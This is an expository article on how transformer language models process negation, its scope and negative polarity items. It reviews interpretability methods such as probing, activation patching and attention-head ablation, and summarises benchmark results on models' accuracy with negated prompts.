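# How Transformers Represent Negation and Its Scope

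## What negation, scope and polarity are, and how a transformer is examined

Negation turns a statement into its denial, as when "The door is open" becomes "The door is not open". Every human language has it. A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in a text and predict how it continues. Researchers who study negation in transformers examine where in the network a word like "not" has a detectable effect, which of the surrounding words it applies to, and how it changes the prediction. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks, and takes much of its vocabulary from linguistics. It also matters for AI safety, because some methods for checking whether a model is honest read the same internal vectors that "not" alters, and because developers phrase many instructions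 to models as prohibitions.

### Cue, scope, polarity and truth

A negation cue is the word or affix that expresses the negation. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) gives examples of cues that are one word ("not", "never"), several words ("no more"), or part of a word (the "im" in "imprecise"). The most common cue in English is "not". *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (Kletz, Candito and Amsili, 2024) puts it at 57% of all cues and "no" at 21%, and restricts its experiments to "not" and "n't".

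The scope is the part of the sentence whose content the cue denies. In "I'm not going anywhere but my brother will leave", the speaker denies going anywhere and affirms that the brother will leave, so the scope of "not" covers "I" and "going anywhere" and stops before "but". The subject "I" is in the scope even though it comes before the cue, because the speaker denies a whole proposition, including its subject. Annotation schemes mark scope differently. ConanDoyle-neg includes the subject and excludes the cue, while BioScope excludes the subject and includes the cue. Kletz and colleagues approximate the scope grammatically, taking the negated verb and everything that depends on it except "not" itself, coordinated clauses and parentheses.

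Polarity is whether a clause is worded as affirmative or negated. It is independent of truth value, which is whether the clause is true or false. "Paris is in France" is affirmative and true, "Paris is in Australia" is affirmative and false, "Paris is not in Australia" is negated and true, and "Paris is not in France" is negated and false. An experimenter needs all four kinds to distinguish a trace of negation from a trace of falsehood. If the only examples were "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", a classifier that just spotted the word "not" would appear to detect falsehood.

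Classical logic defines negation as an operator that turns true into false and false into true, and adding "not" to a sentence does flip its truth value. But negation is less tidy in grammar than in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) recalls that Gottlob Frege compared "Christ is immortal" with "Christ lives forever" and asked which thought was the affirmative one. The two sentences express much the same thing, but only the first contains a negative affix, "im-".

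Most of the experiments rely on minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the presence of negation. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Any difference inside the model between the two texts must come from the added word, but some of it may be trivial, since an extra "not" also moves every later word one position along. The negated text also allows many more answers, including mammals, birds, fish and insects, because few animals are amphibians.

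### Where the definitions strain

In "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there", the cue "not" has two possible scopes. Either Kim stayed away because Bob was there, or Kim went, but for some other reason. Only intonation or context can distinguish the two readings. "Everybody didn't leave" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that everybody stayed or only that some people did. In "I don't think it will rain", the cue is in the main clause, but listeners usually apply it to the subordinate clause and understand that the speaker thinks it will stay dry.

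Negating a word with an affix can mean something different from negating it with "not". "She is happy" and "she is not happy" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "She is happy" and "she is unhappy" are contraries, which cannot both be true but are both false if her mood is neutral. Double negation in ordinary English therefore often fails to cancel, and a person who is "not unhappy" need not be happy. In many varieties of English, a second negative only repeats the first, as in "I can't get no satisfaction", so a reader can't infer the number of denials from the number of cues.

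Words like "rarely" and "seldom" contain no negative affix and allow that something happens occasionally, but grammatically they behave much like "not". Zhou and colleagues exclude "seldom", "unhappy" and "nobody" from their study. Results about "not" may or may not apply to these words.

### Negative polarity items

A negative polarity item is a word such as "any", "anyone" or "ever" that English normally allows only in certain contexts, mostly negated ones. For example, "Sam didn't find any books" is acceptable, but "Sam found any books" is not. Linguists say that the negation cue, here "n't", licenses the item within a particular part of the sentence. "Any book was not found by Sam" is unacceptable, even though its verb is negated, because "any" is outside that part.

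That zone is smaller than the scope. Within the negated clause it takes in the words to the right of the cue and leaves out those to the left:

| Words | Inside the scope of "not"? | Could "any" or "anyone" normally stand here? |
|---|---|---|
| I | yes | no |
| 'm not | (the cue) | |
| going anywhere | yes | yes |
| but my brother will leave | no | no |

An "any" word can also come before the negation cue, as in "Examples with any relevance to that issue didn't come up", where "any" is embedded in the subject, but this is rare. In a large corpus of American English, Kletz and colleagues found 35,938 sentences with an "any" word to the right of the cue and 711 with one to its left within the scope. They read 250 of the left-hand cases, and fewer than 3% were genuine examples.

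These items make a convenient test of scope for a language model because the right word depends on its position relative to the cue and can be chosen without factual knowledge. The experimenter hides the word and checks whether the model prefers "any" or "some" in the gap, or whether the right word can be predicted from the vectors of neighbouring words.

The test has limits, because "few", "rarely", "doubt" and if-clauses also license "any". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these contexts, like negation, generally allow inferences from a set to its subsets. For example, "I haven't eaten fruit" implies "I haven't eaten kumquats", whereas "I have eaten fruit" implies nothing about kumquats. A model that places "any" correctly has therefore learned a grammatical pattern in which negation is the main case, but it might still draw the wrong conclusion from a negated sentence.

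### The parts of a transformer

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cut can go straight through a cue: BERT, an early transformer, splits "don't" into "don", an apostrophe and "t". At each token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one layer's work as

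$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has joined it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Each layer adds to the stream, so the last vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that the layers have written since.

The attention part of a layer consists of many parallel attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over the available positions and brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer then applies a non-linear transformation to each position separately, and much of the model's stored factual knowledge appears to be retrieved there. Only attention carries information between positions, so any effect of "not" on another word's vector must pass through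 an attention head.

In models that generate text, such as the Llama family, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "I'm not going anywhere", the vector at "I" therefore contains no information about "not", even though "I" is within its scope. BERT and its relatives, which fill in hidden words, attend in both directions, so a finding about scope in BERT may have no counterpart in Llama.

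To predict the next token, the model multiplies the vector at the last token of the prompt by the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. To measure the effect of "not", one can therefore compare the logit of "frog" minus the logit of "dog" across a minimal pair.

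### Methods for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal vectors, such as whether the sentence contains "not". High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Presence is weak evidence of use because the residual stream holds so much information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists sentence structure, world knowledge and truthfulness among the properties that probes have recovered. A powerful probe may also learn to compute the property itself, so careful experimenters prefer simple probes and train the same probe on random labels for comparison.

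Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses an internal vector to produce its output. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves the vector, then runs the model on a second prompt with the saved vector in place of its own and observes how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the swap matters. Copying a vector from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether the vector is sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original vector was necessary. The two tests can disagree when an answer needs two components at once, because restoring one is not enough, but damaging either changes the answer. A narrower variant, path patching, lets the swap affect only one chosen later component. The main weakness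 of patching is that it finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts, so its results do not support claims about other prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of measure and the method of corrupting the prompt can also change the conclusion.

Ablation means switching off a component to see what depends on it, typically by setting its output to zero or to an average. Zhou and colleagues use a gentler version, in which a head may attend only to the first token and the current one. In the six models they measured, the last token of the prompt already gave those two tokens between 64% and 80% of its attention on average. Harsher ablations can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which makes the damage hard to interpret. Other heads may also compensate for the ablated one,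 making it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, though the remaining 30% is usually still large enough to notice.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix early, to a vector from a middle layer or to the output of a single component, and lists the words that score highest. It takes little compute and the results are easy to read, but they can mislead. A middle-layer vector may not be in the same format as a final-layer vector, and a word on the list may play no part in the computation.

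A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them for any input. Each direction is a sparse feature, and researchers guess at its meaning from the texts on which it is active. The dictionary is not unique, and according to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed. A general feature may also be inactive on inputs that a more specific feature covers, so a feature for negation could miss "never" if "never" had its own feature.

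Steering adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs, at a strength the experimenter sets. The direction is often an average difference between two groups of vectors. When the groups are the negated and affirmative members of minimal pairs, the result is a negation direction for the layer and position the vectors came from. If steering changes the output, the direction can influence behaviour, but the model may also represent the same thing in other ways. A readable direction does not guarantee control. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods, including steering, failed to correct a model's errors even though its internal representations were nearly perfect.

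### Why "not" is a hard case

Much of what researchers know about how models produce answers comes from fact recall, and there a simple picture works well. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in an open model called Pythia-2.8b. Some heads read "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others read "country" and raise the logits of many countries, Italy and Spain alike. "Italy" wins because it gains from both. The contributions are largely independent of each other, to the point that a head which looks up sports still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. (Early results suggested that the independence is less clean in larger models.)

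Negation does not fit this picture, as Zhou and colleagues point out, because "not" can attach to any concept and so favours no particular answer by itself. If "not" simply added a fixed amount to each token's logit, that addition would have to lower "frog" relative to "dog" after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", but raise it after "An animal that is not a mammal is a". No fixed addition can do both. Somewhere before the output, the model has to combine "not" with the phrase it negates and write something into the residual stream that depends on the two together.

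## Registering a negation and answering it correctly

A language model can register a negation, in the sense that "not" shifts its prediction in the right direction, and still give the wrong answer because the shift is too small. Zhou and colleagues call shifting in the right direction "sensitivity" and answering correctly "accuracy". Many disagreements about whether models understand negation arise because some tests measure sensitivity and others measure accuracy.

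### Sensitivity and accuracy

Take the prompts "An animal that is an amphibian is a" ($P_+$) and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" ($P_-$). Let $y_+$ be a correct answer to the affirmative prompt, here "frog", and $y_-$ a correct answer to the negated one, here "mammal". If $\ell_P(t)$ is the logit of token $t$ at the final position of prompt $P$, then the lead of answer $a$ over answer $b$ is

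$$\Delta(P; a, b) = \ell_P(a) - \ell_P(b)$$

Accuracy on negated prompts is the fraction of the $N$ pairs in which the correct answer leads:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[\Delta(P_-^{(n)}; y_-^{(n)}, y_+^{(n)}) > 0\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Sensitivity is the fraction of pairs in which the lead of $y_-$ is larger with "not" than without it:

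$$\mathrm{Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[\Delta(P_-^{(n)}; y_-^{(n)}, y_+^{(n)}) > \Delta(P_+^{(n)}; y_-^{(n)}, y_+^{(n)})\right]$$

Suppose that without "not" the logits are 12 for "frog" and 7 for "mammal", and that with "not" they are 10 and 9. The lead of "mammal" over "frog" rises from −5 to −1. The model is sensitive to the negation on this pair because the lead grows, but it still answers incorrectly because the lead remains negative. Adding "not" reduces the ratio of the probability of "frog" to that of "mammal" from about 148 ($e^5$) to about 2.7 ($e^1$).

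Sensitivity is the easier test to pass, because a shift of 0.01 counts as much as a shift of 4. To check that their scores were not due to chance, Zhou and colleagues replaced the real answers with two arbitrary tokens per item and repeated this 500 times. The average shift was larger for the real answers than for the arbitrary tokens (p < 0.002 for every model). But the shift could also have a simpler explanation, since a word that only lowered the model's confidence in "frog" would narrow the gap even if the model had not computed what "not an amphibian" covers.

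### The dispute over BERT

Early research looked mainly at accuracy. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added negation cues to fill-in-the-blank sentences and compared the top answers. The larger version of BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability after "cannot". In the largest group of sentences, built from about 20,000 facts, its top answer was the same with and without the cue 45% of the time. Kassner and Schütze concluded that such models mostly ignore negation. The probability of the answer was generally somewhat lower in the negated version, which may have reflected a slight sensitivity to negation, but they found no probability threshold that separated valid answers from invalid ones.

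They conceded that the test was harsh in one respect, because a model that has to fill a blank cannot decline to answer. Some of the odd-looking answers were also reasonable. After "The capital of X is not", BERT suggested "listed", "known" and "mentioned", which are more likely continuations in real text than the name of a random city.

Kassner and Schütze also tested whether BERT could learn negation at all by training a fresh copy on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It reproduced about 90% of the training facts but only 20% of the facts they had held back. After further training to classify sentences as true or false, it classified all the held-back sentences correctly. They suspected that negation is hard for these models because negated sentences are rare in ordinary text, but even with this balanced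 corpus the model failed to generalise until it had direct supervision.

Ettinger, in *What BERT is not* (2019), used test sentences from psycholinguistics and also found "clear failures with the meaning of negation", but warned that the test sets were small. Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022), in *Context Matters*, objected that nearly all such work studied the semantics of negation and neglected its pragmatics, or how speakers use it in context. They put a context sentence before the fill-in-the-blank sentence and obtained a "much more optimistic" picture. Kletz, Amsili and Candito repeated the test with added controls in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024). Several models that had looked sensitive to negation, including the larger BERT, passed the basic test but failed the controls, so their earlier success may have had another cause.

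Later work improved these models, but they still made many errors. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, trained BERT to distinguish the real next sentence of a text from the same sentence with its polarity reversed. On CondaQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions about negated passages, the larger BERT's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.9%. The share of questions it answered correctly for both the original passage and all three edited versions rose from 3.6% to 11.1%.

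Zhou and colleagues suggest that the dispute stayed open because models contain competing mechanisms, some of which process negation while others work against it.

### Shortcut heads

To test this, they wrote 162 questions about animals, foods, cities, tools and similar subjects, with some help from GPT-4. They put each question into four wordings, which gave 648 pairs of negated and affirmative prompts. One negated prompt is "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". Its affirmative version replaces "not" with "indeed", so the later words keep roughly the same positions. All six models are base models with around 7 billion parameters, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

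| Model | Accuracy, affirmative (%) | Accuracy, negated (%) | Sensitivity (%) | Accuracy, negated, after ablation (%) | Ablation starts at layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
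| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

Sensitivity is 95–98%, but accuracy on the negated prompts is only 45–58%. The choice of answer words explains little of the gap. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits over several correct answers instead of using one, accuracy on negated prompts rose only to 53–64%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to attention heads in the middle and late layers. These heads pick up "amphibian" from the prompt and raise the logit of "frog" at the final position, much as they would if "not" were absent. Zhou and colleagues call them shortcut heads because the heads rely on which words tend to occur together.

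The evidence comes from attention-sink ablation, a gentle form of ablation in which Zhou and colleagues restrict a head to attending to the first token and the current one. The first token marks the start of the text and has no meaning of its own. Heads tend to attend to it when they have no particular function to perform, so it acts as a "sink" for their attention. An ablated head can no longer bring in information from "amphibian" or "not", but the MLP layers and the rest of the network keep working. The researchers ablated every head from a chosen layer to the last, tried each possible starting layer, and recorded the best result.

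Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64% and 69%. The best starting layer was always in the second half of the network, where accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level, so the late heads added little even on affirmative prompts. Removing heads can therefore make a model answer negated prompts better, which would be hard to explain if the model didn't represent the negation.

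Zhou and colleagues also ablated heads in Llama 3.1 a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they ablated the heads around layer 14 and rose when they ablated those around layer 17. Ablating much later layers made little difference. So the heads that the model needs for negation come just before the ones that interfere with it.

The improvement is probably slightly overstated, because the best layer was chosen using the same items on which the gain is reported. The model still answers about a third of the negated prompts incorrectly after the ablation. Other shortcuts may remain in earlier layers, or the model's handling of negation may be too weak on those items.

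An accuracy near 50% could also mean that a model is guessing, since the measure compares only two answers. Zhou and colleagues tested this possibility on saved copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply early in training, then recovered and levelled off. A guessing model would have stayed near 50%, so the drop points to a systematic preference for the affirmative answer. OLMo 2 was already sensitive to negation at an early stage. Plausibly, it first learned to associate amphibians with frogs and only later learned to let "not" outweigh this association. Zhou and colleagues propose that the shortcut heads formed during the drop, but they infer this from the answers at each stage and report no ablations of the earlier copies.

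### How often answers change in newer models

The figures above come from base models and from comparing two chosen words. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the written answers of instruction-following models, including two closed commercial ones. They took questions with known answers from six existing datasets: two about facts, two that require reasoning over a supplied text, and two about images. They inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. After filtering, they had 105,048 question pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?".

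Each model received the two versions separately. Yoon and colleagues kept the cases where the model answered the original question correctly and counted how often its answer changed under negation. Repeating "Madrid" counts as a failure because the answer hasn't changed. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed, overall and for the two factual datasets. PopQA consists of questions, and RippleEdits consists of sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not".

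| Model | All datasets (%) | Factual questions (%) | Factual completions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 28.9 | 43.3 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 39.1 | 40.8 | 14.1 |
| OLMo 3-7B | 46.0 | 56.2 | 32.0 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.4 | 58.1 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9 | 55.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6 | 68.2 | 44.8 |

Llama and OLMo accept only text, so their overall figures leave out the two image datasets. Comparisons between models are rough, because each row covers only the original questions that the model had answered correctly, which ranged from 32% to 54% across models.

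Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate rises with size, from 39% to 63%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) cites an evaluation of older models, GPT-3 and its contemporaries, in which larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, or even worse, unless they were instruction-tuned.

When an answer did change, the new answer belonged to the same category as the old one between 87% and 98% of the time, for instance another city in place of Madrid. The models usually gave the kind of answer the question called for, and their main error was repeating the one answer it ruled out.

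Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, although the strength of this pattern varied between models. This counts against the idea that a model looks up the answer and then excludes it, because knowing the answer better should make it easier to exclude. Models also had favourite answers to negated questions. A model that usually says "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country does well on Spain and badly on France. Yoon and colleagues were able to compare cases where the favourite answer matched the original answer with cases where it didn't for 44 combinations of model and dataset. In 42 of them, the model changed its answer less often when the two matched. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 34% of the matching cases and 53% of the others.

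Their analysis of the models' internals suggests that the components that respond to negation are still active when the model fails, but have a weaker effect. They therefore devised a training method that amplifies the shift "not" already produces. It starts from the logits

$$\tilde{\ell}(\beta) = \ell_{P_+} + \beta\,(\ell_{P_-} - \ell_{P_+})$$

With $\beta = 1$, these are the model's ordinary logits on the negated prompt, and larger values exaggerate the effect of "not". In the frog example, $\beta = 2.5$ changes the logits from 10 and 9 to 7 and 12. If "frog" and "mammal" were the model's top two answers to the affirmative prompt, "mammal" now leads by as much as "frog" did on that prompt. Yoon and colleagues choose the smallest $\beta$ that gives some alternative a lead this large, capped at 20, and train the model to match the result. The correction is therefore larger when the model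 was more confident in its original answer.

They trained Gemma 3-12B in this way on PopQA. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on new PopQA questions and from 47% to 85% on the other five datasets. The average score on four tests of general ability fell by 0.4 points. Amplifying the shift largely fixed the behaviour, so for this model at least, much of the problem was that the shift was too small.

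### Is the question too odd?

Few people would ask "What is not the capital of Spain?". Someone who heard it might assume a slip of the tongue and answer "Madrid", and a model trained to be helpful might do the same. Yoon and colleagues did not filter out such questions, because they told the model that checked them to judge grammaticality, "not naturalness". They also give no figures for how people answer the same questions.

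Hasan and colleagues asked 29 models whether conclusions followed from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". Accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between differently worded questions with the same meaning. One reason they discuss is that a question such as "Is it not probable that...?" can sound like an invitation to say yes. A wrong answer to such a question may reflect a different reading of it, and the same could be true of a wrong answer to the question about Spain.

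The oddness of the questions is probably not the main cause, however, because all eight models did worse when there was no question, changing their answers less often on the sentences to complete than on the factual questions. These sentences are also odd, since people rarely say what someone's occupation is not, but they contain no obvious slip to correct. Zhou and colleagues also found many errors with wordings that a person might well use, such as the list of animals that are not amphibians, and in base models, which are not trained to guess what a user meant to ask.

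Charitable interpretation is an even weaker explanation for the favourite answers. A model that assumed "not" was a mistake would have no reason to do so more often when the original answer was also its usual reply to negated questions. Although the strangeness of the questions does not explain this pattern of errors, some of the repetition may well come from models trying to make sense of a strange request, so the rates in the table are a poor guide to how often models misread "not" in ordinary text.

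### Translation

Some of the same models handle "not" well when they only have to translate it. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine et al., 2026), a study of how models represent negation across languages, reports that six open models preserved polarity almost perfectly in translation. Four of the six also appear in the table above, including Llama 3.1-8B, which changed its answer in only 28.9% of cases.

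Translating a negation requires less of the model than answering a negated question. The model has to put the target language's word or construction for "not" in the right place, but it doesn't have to work out what the negation leaves open, and no strongly associated word like "Madrid" competes with the right output. This contrast makes it unlikely that models fail on negated questions because they overlook the word "not". The difficulty seems to arise when they have to use the negation to choose an answer.

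### Stronger models and models that reason first

Closed models can be flawless on some quite intricate problems involving negation. Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, tested whether models can follow a definition of "not" that the prompt supplies. Their puzzles consist of rules such as these: a is true if b is true, b is true if c is not, c is true if d is not, and d is true if b is not. The last three rules form a loop that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. Whether a is true then depends on the convention in force:

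- If a has to be true in at least one consistent assignment, the answer is no, because there are none.
- If a has to be true in every consistent assignment, the answer is yes, for the same reason.
- Under a convention with a third truth value, a is undefined.
- If "not c" means that an attempt to prove c has failed, the attempt goes round the loop forever.

Logic-solving programs supplied the correct answers for 120 sets of rules under each convention. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got every one right. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, reached 94.8%. Most of its errors were on the third convention, where it correctly identified the loop as undefined but then gave "false" as its final answer. Three open models scored between 31% and 74% across the conventions.

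Claude Sonnet 5 scored 100% on the puzzles but changed its answer only 60% of the time on the benchmark of Yoon and colleagues. The two tasks differ in several ways. The puzzles state exactly what "not" means and involve no facts from training that could compete with the right answer. Working through the rules step by step also helps to solve them, and a model has little reason to do that for a question about the capital of Spain.

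Reasoning before answering should help with negated questions. A model that first writes that Madrid is the capital and that it must therefore name something else can use that text when it chooses its answer. In the tests of Zhou and colleagues, the model had to do all the computation before producing its first token. But neither Yoon and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues compare the same model with and without reasoning, and Yoon and colleagues do not say whether the two closed models reasoned before they answered. The results for open models in the puzzle study are a reason for caution, because DeepSeek-R1 32B, which reasons before it answers, scored 31% under the convention with a third truth value, while Qwen2.5-coder 32B, a model of the same size built for programming, scored 74%.

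## Scope: do hidden states mark which words are negated?

In "I'm not going anywhere but my brother will leave", "not" applies to "going" but doesn't affect "leave". A model could mark the words in the scope of "not", so that the vector at "going" encodes the negation and the vector at "leave" does not. It could also leave the words unmarked and work out what "not" applies to only when it produces an answer.

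To show that a model marks scope, an experimenter has to compare words at the same distance from the negation cue. The vectors of nearby words tend to carry information about each other regardless of the sentence's grammar. "Going" comes right after "not" and "leave" comes seven words after it, so a difference between their vectors might reflect only distance.

The model also has to use the difference. One test would be to copy one word's vector from a negated sentence into the affirmative version. If the model relied on marks of scope, copying a word from inside the scope would push its answer towards the one it gives for the negated sentence, while copying a word outside the scope but equally far from the negation would have little effect.

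Most of the evidence comes from BERT and related models, where the hidden states of words on either side of the negation cue can mark those words as negated. In models that generate text, only the hidden states of words after the cue can do this.

### Traces of "not" in other words

The earliest of these studies, Jumelet and Hupkes's *Do Language Models Understand Anything?* (2018), examined a recurrent network, the type of language model that transformers replaced. A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and updates a running state. Jumelet and Hupkes took sentences from Google Books in which a negation licenses a polarity item ("any" or a related word) and trained a linear probe on the network's state just after each word. The probe classified the word as the negation cue, the polarity item, or a word before, inside or after the licensing scope. It was right for 89.7% of words,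 compared with 72.5% for a probe trained on averages of ready-made word vectors, which ignore word order.

The probe correctly labelled 90.3% of the words directly after the scope ended, so the network's state did change at that boundary. Further on, the probe often mislabelled words as "inside", and its accuracy for all words after the scope was only 75.2%. Jumelet and Hupkes did not compare words at equal distances from the cue, so the probe may have relied partly on how recently "not" had appeared.

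In *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019) asked similar questions about BERT, using 136,000 generated sentences and nine kinds of context that license the polarity items "any" or "ever". In "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery", the word "whether" licenses "ever". Moving "ever" in front of "wonder" takes it out of the scope of "whether" and makes the sentence unacceptable. Probes on BERT's vectors detected almost perfectly whether a sentence contained a licensing word, but so did a baseline that ignored word order. The BERT probes were inconsistent at detecting whether the polarity item was in the licensing word's scope.

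In a different test on the same sentences, BERT was trained to judge acceptability and almost always scored the acceptable member of a pair higher than the unacceptable one. It did worse when it had to classify both members correctly, much as models can be sensitive to negation without being accurate. Even perfect scores would be weak evidence that BERT represents scope, because the generated sentences never place an item after its licensing word but outside its scope. A model could therefore succeed using word order alone.

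In *Tracking the Traces of Passivization and Negation in Contextualized Representations*, Celikkanat, Virpioja and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to tell from a single word's vector whether it came from a sentence such as "The boy is playing the piano" or its negated version, "The boy is not playing the piano". For BERT, accuracy was 99–100% with the verb, 86–98% with the subject and 77–90% with the object, depending on the layer. "Piano" means the same in both sentences, so its vector must contain information about the rest of the sentence. Celikkanat and colleagues then removed from the vectors the directions that the classifier had used. After two rounds, a newly trained classifier performed at chance.

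However, all three words are in the scope of "not", so the experiment shows that "not" leaves a trace in the words it applies to but can't show that the trace is weaker in words outside its scope.

### Attention from the scope to the cue

If a word's vector contains information about a "not" elsewhere in the sentence, some attention head must have moved it there. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, looked for heads in which words in the scope attend mainly to the cue and other words attend elsewhere. They treated each head as a classifier that labels a word as in scope if the word attends to the cue more than to any other token. This classifier needs no training, so it can't learn the task by itself as a trained probe could.

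The best head in the smaller version of BERT, in layer 8, was right 76% of the time when it placed a word in the scope, and it found 42% of the words that belonged there. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 53.8 out of 100, compared with 9.0 for an average head. Declaring every word to be in the scope scores 50.7, although Zhao and Bethard consider this baseline somewhat unrealistic because the attention mechanism isn't given the cue's location. The best heads in the larger BERT and in two versions of RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was trained differently, scored between 31 and 41.

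Zhao and Bethard fitted a regression to the BERT head's attention to the cue and found that whether a word was in the scope explained far more of the variance than its distance from the cue. The same head also performed best on both Sherlock Holmes stories and product reviews, two datasets with different genres and annotation rules.

Zhao and Bethard then trained the models to label scope and, for comparison, trained other copies to memorise arbitrary labels for words. The best head's score rose to 67.7 after scope training and stayed at about 53 after arbitrary training. The whole trained model scored 92.8, so it must have used more than this one head. In the larger BERT and RoBERTa models, scope training improved the heads no more than the arbitrary task did, which suggests that these models represent scope differently. They did not switch off any heads, so their results don't show whether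 the models depend on this attention pattern.

### Comparing words at the same distance

Kletz and colleagues made the comparison that the earlier probing studies lacked. They divided each sentence into four zones: words before the scope, words in the scope to the left of "not", words in the scope to the right of "not" (the licensing scope), and words after the scope. In their example, the sentence about the brother begins with "I have my taxi and", so it contains all four zones.

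Kletz and colleagues trained one probe for each of four models, using 64,000 sentences, half of which contained "not". The probe received the vector of one randomly chosen word and predicted whether "not" occurred anywhere in the sentence. They excluded the vectors of "not" itself, the pieces of contractions such as "don't", and auxiliary verbs, because these would have made the task too easy. On new sentences, the probes were right 72–77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

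They then applied the probes to sentences in which "not" licenses an "any" word, and sorted the results by zone and by distance from "not". If $A_z(d)$ is the accuracy for words in zone $z$ at position $d$ relative to "not", the gain from being in the scope is

$$G = \frac{1}{14}\left[\sum_{d=-8}^{-1}\bigl(A_{\text{in, left}}(d)-A_{\text{before}}(d)\bigr)+\sum_{d=3}^{8}\bigl(A_{\text{in, right}}(d)-A_{\text{after}}(d)\bigr)\right]$$

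The second sum starts at 3 because the two words after "not" are always in its scope.

Kletz and colleagues trained a second set of probes to test whether the models connect "not" with polarity items. They hid an "any" or "some" word and had the probes predict which kind it was from another word's vector. This is harder because both kinds are often possible.

| Model | Accuracy, detecting "not" (%) | Gain in scope (points) | Accuracy, "any" or "some" (%) | Gain in scope (points) |
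|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 74.3 | 3.0 | 64.2 | 7.4 |
| BERT, large | 73.1 | 3.5 | 63.7 | 3.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 72.1 | 2.6 | 56.6 | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa, large | 76.6 | 2.6 | 68.6 | 8.7 |

Words in the scope of "not" carry more information about it than words outside the scope at the same distance. The difference is small but consistent, and it was statistically significant at every position (p < 0.001).

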